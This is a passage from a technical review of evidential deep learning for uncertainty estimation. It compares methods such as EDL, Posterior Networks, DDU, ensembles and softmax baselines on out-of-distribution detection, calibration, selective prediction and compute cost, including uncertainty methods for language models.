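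The calibration results held up better, since they involve only in-distribution questions. Using the released code, McNamara measured calibration errors on OpenBookQA of 3.1 points for IB-EDL and 4.3 for EDL, a smaller gap than Li and colleagues reported. Each figure comes from one training run, and the two implementations of IB-EDL differed by up to 0.14 in their corrected AUROCs.

### Requirements for a fair test

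A fair test must score familiar and unfamiliar questions with the same number of classes, and that number must match the number of answer options in the questions. McNamara recommends reporting both class counts and checking them for every dataset. Dividing entropy by its maximum, ln K for K classes, does not reliably correct for a mismatch in class counts. With the released code, the mismatch still inflated the AUROC of this normalised entropy by up to 0.311.

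Datasets with different numbers of options are harder to compare. McNamara reduced CommonsenseQA to four options by excluding questions whose answer was E, but this also changed the test set, and both changes contributed to the drop in AUROC. Choosing datasets that already have the same number of options avoids the problem.

The test should also specify what kind of change it measures. McNamara suggests treating other science and common-sense questions as near-OOD, mathematics as far-OOD, and a change in the number of options as a separate "task OOD" case. Under matched conditions, vacuity had no consistent advantage on the mathematics questions. With the new code, vacuity scored 0.898 and the largest mean probability scored 0.891 for EDL, but for IB-EDL vacuity scored 0.723 and the largest mean probability scored 0.870.

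### Distilling several prompts into one model

Evidential outputs can also save computation. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* distills a teacher that runs Mistral-7B with 10 to 20 differently worded prompts and takes a weighted average of the predictions. A student with the same architecture learns to output a Dirichlet that fits the teacher's individual predictions, using the loss from ensemble distribution distillation. The student needs one pass per text and ran 11 to 36 times faster than the teacher.

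The Dirichlet student's calibration relative to the other models varied by dataset. On questions from Yahoo Answers, the calibration error was 4 points for the Dirichlet student, 12 for a softmax student trained on the teacher's average predictions, and 19 for the teacher. On YouTube comments, it was 10 points for the Dirichlet student, 2 for the softmax student and 3 for the teacher. With a different, Bayesian teacher, the softmax student was better calibrated than the Dirichlet student on three of four datasets.

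In the OOD detection experiment, the models learned to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Using mutual information, the Dirichlet student separated film reviews from Amazon reviews with an AUROC of 0.82, while the teacher scored 0.47. The student cannot have learned this separation from the teacher's disagreement alone, and the paper attributes it to early stopping or the structure of the Dirichlet. Film reviews are not OOD under the label rule, because they have the same two labels.

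The student's total entropy separated Yahoo questions from Amazon reviews perfectly, but McNamara notes that the output space could explain this difference too. Amazon has two classes, so entropy cannot exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Yahoo has ten, and the student's entropy there averaged 2.16.

### Evidence for individual tokens

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, apply Dirichlet formulas to free-form text without any fine-tuning. Their method, LogTokU, takes the K largest logits at each step and uses them directly as concentration parameters. Expected entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, and epistemic uncertainty is

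K / (the sum over k of (α_k + 1))

K is the same at every step, which avoids the class-count problem. The method is meant to distinguish a model that has learned several good answers from one that has learned none. For example, when asked to name a US president, Llama 2 gave its most likely name a probability of only 0.377, although several names were correct. High logits for many names would give high aleatoric but low epistemic uncertainty.

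The weak point is the logits' overall level, which cross-entropy leaves undetermined. LogTokU assigns an epistemic uncertainty of 0.050 to logits of 20 and 18 but only 0.033 to logits of 30 and 28, although the softmax probabilities are the same. Ma and colleagues argue that training constrains the level, because they can rewrite cross-entropy as an evidential loss plus terms that restrain the logits. But the sum is still cross-entropy, so any information in the level must come from how training proceeds, as in the experiment with spoken command words.

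The LogTokU score does seem to carry some information about whether an answer is correct. Ma and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scoring each answer by its least reliable tokens. Its AUROC for identifying wrong answers was between 0.70 and 0.80 for six Llama models, 2 to 7 points above token entropy. This experiment tested error detection, but the score is poorly suited to OOD detection. It multiplies aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so a token can count as reliable when one candidate dominates, even if the model has little evidence overall.

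*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends the idea to models whose logits are hidden by training a smaller proxy model to reproduce their answers and using the proxy's logits. The evidence comes from the proxy, so its usefulness depends on how closely the proxy's gaps in knowledge match the original model's.

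## Measured performance against softmax confidence

Most comparisons come from papers that introduce one of the methods compared, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the others. In November 2026, Hofman and colleagues published a broader comparison as part of probly, training and testing more than 20 methods with the same code. Plain softmax classifiers scored better on average than every evidential method tested. The group is not entirely neutral, because Eyke Hüllermeier co-wrote both the benchmark and the theoretical criticisms by Bengs and colleagues, but the code and settings are public.

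### The probly benchmark

For ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues started from published weights for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and trained each network for 20 more epochs. The near-OOD datasets were SSB-hard, whose classes are easy to confuse with ImageNet's thousand classes, and NINCO, which contains 5,879 images that people checked individually to make sure none showed an object from an ImageNet class. The far-OOD datasets were iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, and Textures. For CIFAR-10, they trained the smaller ResNet-18 from scratch, with CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD data and MNIST, SVHN, Textures and photographs of places as the far-OOD data.

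Hofman and colleagues scored each method with the epistemic measure from its original paper, such as mutual information for ensembles and dropout, and vacuity for EDL and the Posterior Network. A single softmax network has no epistemic score, and they do not specify what they used instead, though softmax confidence and entropy are the obvious candidates.

Two of the non-evidential methods are useful for comparison. For each class, the credal wrapper takes the lowest and highest probabilities given by the networks in an ensemble. These ranges define a set of plausible probability vectors, called a credal set, and the uncertainty score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) trains one softmax network with spectral normalisation, fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, and gives a high uncertainty score to images whose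 features fall in low-density regions.

The table shows mean AUROCs over three training runs.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Softmax with temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
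| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| EDL | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior Network | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| Natural Posterior Network | – | – | 0.256 | 0.220 |

On ImageNet, EDL is about four points below the softmax baseline on both kinds of OOD data. This gap is much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which is at most half a point for either method. The Posterior Network is only slightly better than guessing. It used 16 latent dimensions and a separate flow for each of the 1,000 classes, so each flow had to learn a 16-dimensional density from about 1,300 images.

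The differences are smaller on CIFAR-10. EDL's far-OOD score is 0.022 below the baseline's, but the standard deviations are 0.022 for EDL and 0.014 for the baseline, so three runs are too few to establish a real difference. The near-OOD results vary less between runs, and the Posterior Network scores 0.035 below the baseline, well outside that variation.

The Natural Posterior Network had AUROCs of only 0.256 and 0.220 because it usually assigned more evidence to unfamiliar images than to CIFAR-10 test images. Reversing its score would give 0.744 and 0.780. Hofman and colleagues do not explain this reversed ranking, which could come from the method itself or from the benchmark's implementation and settings.

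### Rejecting mistakes and choosing training data

Hofman and colleagues also tested selective prediction, in which a classifier declines to label the images it is most uncertain about. They scored each classifier by its accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over all rejection rates. A classifier with 80% accuracy would score 0.80 if it rejected images at random and 0.98 if it rejected all its mistakes first.

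In a test that used only familiar images and ranked them by total uncertainty, the softmax baseline scored 0.927 on ImageNet, the ensemble 0.935, EDL 0.907 and the Posterior Network 0.879. On CIFAR-10, the baseline scored 0.993, EDL 0.987 and the Posterior Network 0.989. EDL's deficit is therefore not limited to vacuity or to OOD detection. Part of it may reflect lower accuracy, because a less accurate classifier scores lower even if it ranks its mistakes equally well.

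A third test suggests that EDL sometimes failed to learn the task at all. In active learning, a model starts with a few labelled examples and repeatedly chooses more, favouring those it is most uncertain about. On a dataset of measurements from images of the 26 capital letters, an ordinary network that added examples at random averaged 93% accuracy over the rounds, while EDL averaged 18%. Poor choices of examples can hardly explain this gap, because 11,000 of the 16,000 available examples had labels by the last round. Either EDL is hard to train on such data or the benchmark's settings were a poor fit for it.

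### Why published results conflict

A weak baseline can make a new method look much better than it is. Tang and colleagues describe VI-EDL as state of the art and report that it separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.73 for softmax. Hofman and colleagues' softmax network, with the same ResNet-18 architecture, scored 0.872 on the same pair of datasets. Nearly all of VI-EDL's 15-point advantage would disappear against that baseline. Tang and colleagues' softmax network was a poor classifier, and a network that has not learned good features for its own classes is also likely to be worse at detecting inputs that lack those features.

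The size of the problem also matters. Sensoy and colleagues' early experiments used digits and five CIFAR-10 classes, and much of the later work stayed at a similar scale. In the probly benchmark, EDL comes close to softmax on CIFAR-10 but falls clearly behind on ImageNet, where the images and network are larger and there are 100 times as many classes.

EDL's prior gives reason to expect trouble with many classes. If the other classes have no evidence, the leading class needs 80 units of evidence to reach a probability of 0.9 in a ten-class problem, but 8,990 units with 1,000 classes. A softmax network can reach the same probability by lowering the other logits, while EDL cannot reduce the prior's contribution.

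The training signal also weakens as the number of classes grows. When all logits are zero and the network uses exponential outputs with EDL's squared-error loss, the gradient for the correct logit is about −0.09 with ten classes and −0.001 with 1,000. With softmax and cross-entropy, it is about −0.90 and −0.999, respectively. The effect is probably weaker in the benchmark, because the ImageNet networks started from trained weights and the optimiser rescales each layer's updates.

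*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* identifies a related problem with the log loss. With ReLU or softplus outputs, the gradient for a wrong class can't exceed 1/K for K classes, so training corrects misleading evidence more weakly as classes are added. Exponential outputs avoid this limit. The paper also reports that many evidential variants are sensitive to changes in architecture or settings, so a method that worked well in one group's experiments may need retuning in another's.

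Starting from pretrained weights may have put evidential methods at a disadvantage. The published weights come from an ordinary classifier, so the softmax baseline continued training on the same kind of task, while EDL had 20 epochs to adapt to a different loss and the Posterior Network had to learn 1,000 new flows. The ensemble was also at a disadvantage, since all ten members started from the same weights and differed only through the randomness of further training. On CIFAR-10, where every network was trained from scratch, the evidential methods still did not beat softmax.

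Other gains come from errors in evaluation, such as the mismatched class counts that McNamara found in tests of language models.

### The weight of the KL penalty

Hofman and colleagues gave EDL's KL penalty a final weight of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 value matches the original method, but later evidence suggests it is too high for OOD detection. Smaller weights generally helped the methods Shen and colleagues tested, although the penalty in those methods also applies to the correct class. Chen and colleagues found that EDL itself did better with no penalty.

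A lighter penalty might therefore have closed EDL's gap of 0.011 on CIFAR-100 images. A heavy penalty is a less convincing explanation for the gap on ImageNet, which was larger even though the penalty weight was already 100 times smaller. However, the right weight may depend on the number of classes, and the published results do not include a range of weights for ImageNet.

*Evidential deep learning for uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection in jet identification* (Khot, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested EDL on simulated Large Hadron Collider collisions. Quarks and gluons from a collision produce narrow sprays of particles called jets, and a classifier has to identify which kind of particle started each one. A reliable measure of unfamiliarity would be valuable because a jet that fits no known class could be a sign of new physics. Speed also matters because detectors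 have to select in real time which collisions to record.

Khot and colleagues compared EDL's uncertainty with that of ensembles and Bayesian networks on three jet datasets, with two, five and ten classes. They found that the original schedule for the KL penalty was not always best, so they multiplied it by a constant ζ between 0 and 1, because too strong a penalty early in training can push the network towards a flat distribution for every jet. They also report pitfalls in using EDL to detect anomalies, and a more effective way to calculate uncertainty from its outputs than the original one. Both the penalty and the uncertainty score will probably need tuning when EDL is used in a new field.

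### Why softmax confidence is hard to beat

Softmax confidence does better in these tests than the theory might suggest. The extreme confidence in Hein and colleagues' proof occurs far from the training data, but the unfamiliar photographs in a benchmark have pixel values in the same range as the training images.

On such photographs, the weaker feature activations that Pearce and colleagues described matter more. They lower both softmax confidence and evidence, so an evidential output layer often adds little new information.

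A small experiment by Yoon and Kim illustrates how similar softmax and evidential uncertainty can be. They trained a softmax network and an EDL network on two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. Both networks were uncertain mainly along the boundary between the classes, whereas a good measure of unfamiliarity would rise in every direction away from the crescents.

Softmax scores can also be improved with little computation. Temperature scaling raised the far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 0.779 to 0.803, more than half of the ensemble's gain. With three or more classes, dividing all the logits by one constant can change how images rank by confidence. For example, logits of 3, 2 and −10 give a softmax confidence of 0.73, and logits of 3, 1.2 and 1.2 give 0.75. At a temperature of 3, the order reverses, with values of 0.58 and 0.48. The temperature changes how much the number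 of competing classes matters relative to the strength of the closest competitor. However, temperature scaling lowered the selective prediction score on ImageNet from 0.927 to 0.914.

### The choice of score

An evidential network's results also depend on which uncertainty score it uses. *Stop Guessing* (Li, Chen et al., ICLR 2026) proposes that a valid score should fall as an input approaches the optimum of the training loss. Vacuity fails this condition when the training loss is the expected cross-entropy, ψ(S) − ψ(α_y).

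For example, two images of class 1 could have parameters (10, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 1). The first has a loss of 0.19 and the second a loss of 0.77, because half of the second's evidence supports a wrong class. But vacuity is 0.25 for the first and 0.14 for the second, so it ranks the better prediction as more uncertain.

*Stop Guessing* proposes a margin score that compares the leading class with all the others:

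K × (the largest α_k) − S

A higher value means more certainty. The two images score 18 and 9, which is the right order. The formula also equals S(K m − 1), where m is the largest mean probability, so it combines the amount of evidence with how far m exceeds an equal split among the classes.

Paper Notes' *Stop Guessing*, an online summary of the paper, gives these AUPRs for a single VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10:

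| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | 0.490 | 0.665 |
| Mutual information | 0.843 | 0.867 |
| Differential entropy | 0.873 | 0.881 |
| Margin score | 0.874 | 0.889 |

The network is the same in every row, so the 38-point difference on SVHN comes entirely from the scoring formula. The network was trained with the expected cross-entropy and no KL penalty, which allows evidence to build up for several classes at once. Chen and colleagues found almost no difference between scores for standard EDL, whose penalty removes nearly all the evidence for wrong classes. According to the summary, the order of the scores also changes with the loss, so the table is not a general ranking.

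The argument for the margin score is weaker than its results. The score is 0 for both (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100), so it cannot distinguish having no evidence from having strong evidence that the classes are equally likely, which is a distinction second-order distributions are meant to capture. Vacuity fails the proposed condition because it ignores conflict between classes, but a measure of missing evidence should ignore that conflict. The margin score also fails if the condition has to hold for every pair of inputs. Parameters of (1000, 500, 500) give a loss of 0.69 and a margin of 1,000, compared with 0.19 and 18 for (10, 1, 1). The margin score is better understood as a practical detector than as a purer measure of epistemic uncertainty.

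The choice of score matters for ensembles too. The credal wrapper in the probly benchmark uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble, so its advantage of 0.008 to 0.024 in AUROC comes only from how it combines their predictions. When Hofman and colleagues compared formulas for ensemble disagreement on ImageNet, the ensemble's AUROC on NINCO was 0.849 with mutual information and 0.780 with the measure based on the most likely class. They did not repeat this comparison for EDL or the Posterior Network, so a different score might have improved those models' results.

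### Detectors based on feature distances

Some detectors use distances between features and need no second-order distribution. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance from an image's features to those of its k-th closest training image. The Mahalanobis method measures the distance to the nearest class mean and adjusts it for how widely the features vary in each direction. Both can use an existing softmax network without retraining it.

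*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compares these detectors with EDL on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18. The CIFAR-100 images came from 50 classes with no close counterpart in CIFAR-10. Ray's method, GOEN, combines the Mahalanobis distance, the similarity to the class means and the softmax entropy, using features from two layers. The table gives AUROCs and the accuracy of the underlying classifier.

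| Method | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 subset | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 87% | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 |
| EDL | 82% | 0.843 | 0.795 | 0.937 |
| Ensemble of five | 95% | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 |
| Nearest neighbours | 87% | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87% | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 |
| GOEN | 93% | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 |

EDL beats softmax confidence only on random noise, which is the easiest of the three tests to pass with a simple image check. Nearest neighbours are slightly better than softmax on the CIFAR-100 subset and slightly worse on SVHN. The softmax and EDL networks were both weak classifiers, so both methods could probably do better than they did here.

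GOEN's lead should be discounted somewhat. Its final training stage used noise and 5,000 SVHN images that did not overlap with the test images but came from the same dataset. When Ray removed the SVHN images from training, the AUROC on SVHN fell only to 0.922, so those images explain little of the lead. GOEN's better classifier may explain more, because the other distance-based detectors had to use the features of the 87% network.

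Ray also found that tighter feature clusters can harm detection. Adding a loss that pulls each class's features towards their mean lowered GOEN's average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937, although accuracy rose slightly. The drop is consistent with the concern about feature collapse, but the comparison used one training run of each version, and the standard deviation across five runs of the tighter version was 0.009.

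DDU's results at a larger scale are similarly mixed. On CIFAR-10, a single DDU network matched an ensemble of ten. On ImageNet, DDU was better than softmax for far-OOD images, but its near-OOD AUROC of 0.681 was almost ten points below softmax's. DDU and the Posterior Network both rely on a density in feature space, yet DDU did better on all four tests. One likely reason is that DDU fits its density after training an ordinary classifier, so a poor density estimate cannot disrupt the classifier.

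### Adversarial inputs

An attacker can alter an image to change the uncertainty score as well as the predicted class. For example, they can lower an EDL network's uncertainty on an out-of-distribution image by following the gradient that increases the evidence for any class, and the Dirichlet formulas don't prevent this.

Kopetzki and colleagues (2021) tested Dirichlet-based models against adversarial attacks and found that the models' uncertainty estimates were not a robust way to identify mistakes, adversarial images or OOD inputs. These results are less encouraging than those of the original EDL experiments, in which the network was usually uncertain when it misclassified an adversarial image.

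In *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026) agree that EDL makes overconfident errors on adversarial images and propose a remedy that needs no retraining. Their method, C-EDL, creates several versions of each input with transformations that should not change its class, such as rotating a photograph slightly. If the network's outputs for these versions conflict, C-EDL raises the uncertainty. The idea is that an adversarial change often works only for the exact image the attacker calculated it for.

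Barker and colleagues measured coverage, the share of inputs that the model accepts rather than rejects as too uncertain. C-EDL's largest reductions in coverage across their datasets and attacks were about 55% for OOD data and about 90% for adversarial data, while accuracy on familiar inputs stayed high. An attacker who knew the transformations could try to find a change to the input that still works after all of them. C-EDL also runs the network on every version of the input, so it loses part of EDL's speed advantage.

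### Training and inference costs

Speed is the clearest advantage of evidential methods over ensembles, but a plain softmax classifier is just as fast. In Hofman and colleagues' experiments, training a single ImageNet network took about 3 hours on one GPU, while training an ensemble took about 25 hours. On CIFAR-10, the times were about 30 minutes and 5 hours. The table lists the computing requirements for the benchmark's configurations. It also includes nearest neighbours, as in Ray's comparison, and the distillation methods of Shen and colleagues.

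| Method | Networks trained | Passes per input | Additional work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1 | 1 | none |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | fit one number on held-out data |
| EDL | 1 | 1 | tune the penalty |
| Posterior Network | 1 | 1 | train and evaluate one flow per class |
| DDU | 1 | 1 | fit one Gaussian per class |
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 1 | store and search the training features |
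| Dropout | 1 | 100 | none |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 10 | none |
| Ensemble or bootstrap distillation | 101 | 1 | store or recompute the ensemble's predictions |

Single-pass methods differ in how much computation and memory they need. On ImageNet, the Posterior Network has 1,000 flows with six transformations each, so every image goes through 6,000 transformations after the encoder. Nearest-neighbour methods store the features of the whole training set, while DDU stores only the means and covariances.

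*Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) adds an evidential output to an already trained network, with little extra computation and no loss of accuracy. The paper describes the method's benefits as largely empirical and reports that multiplying the ordinary logits by a single number is often enough to make them usable as Dirichlet parameters.

Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for users who need good results on every task, and DDU where efficiency matters. On far-OOD ImageNet images, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.041 higher than the softmax baseline's, but it took about eight times the training time and ten times as many passes. Temperature scaling raised AUROC by 0.024 with almost no extra compute. EDL used about as much compute as the baseline and scored 0.036 lower.
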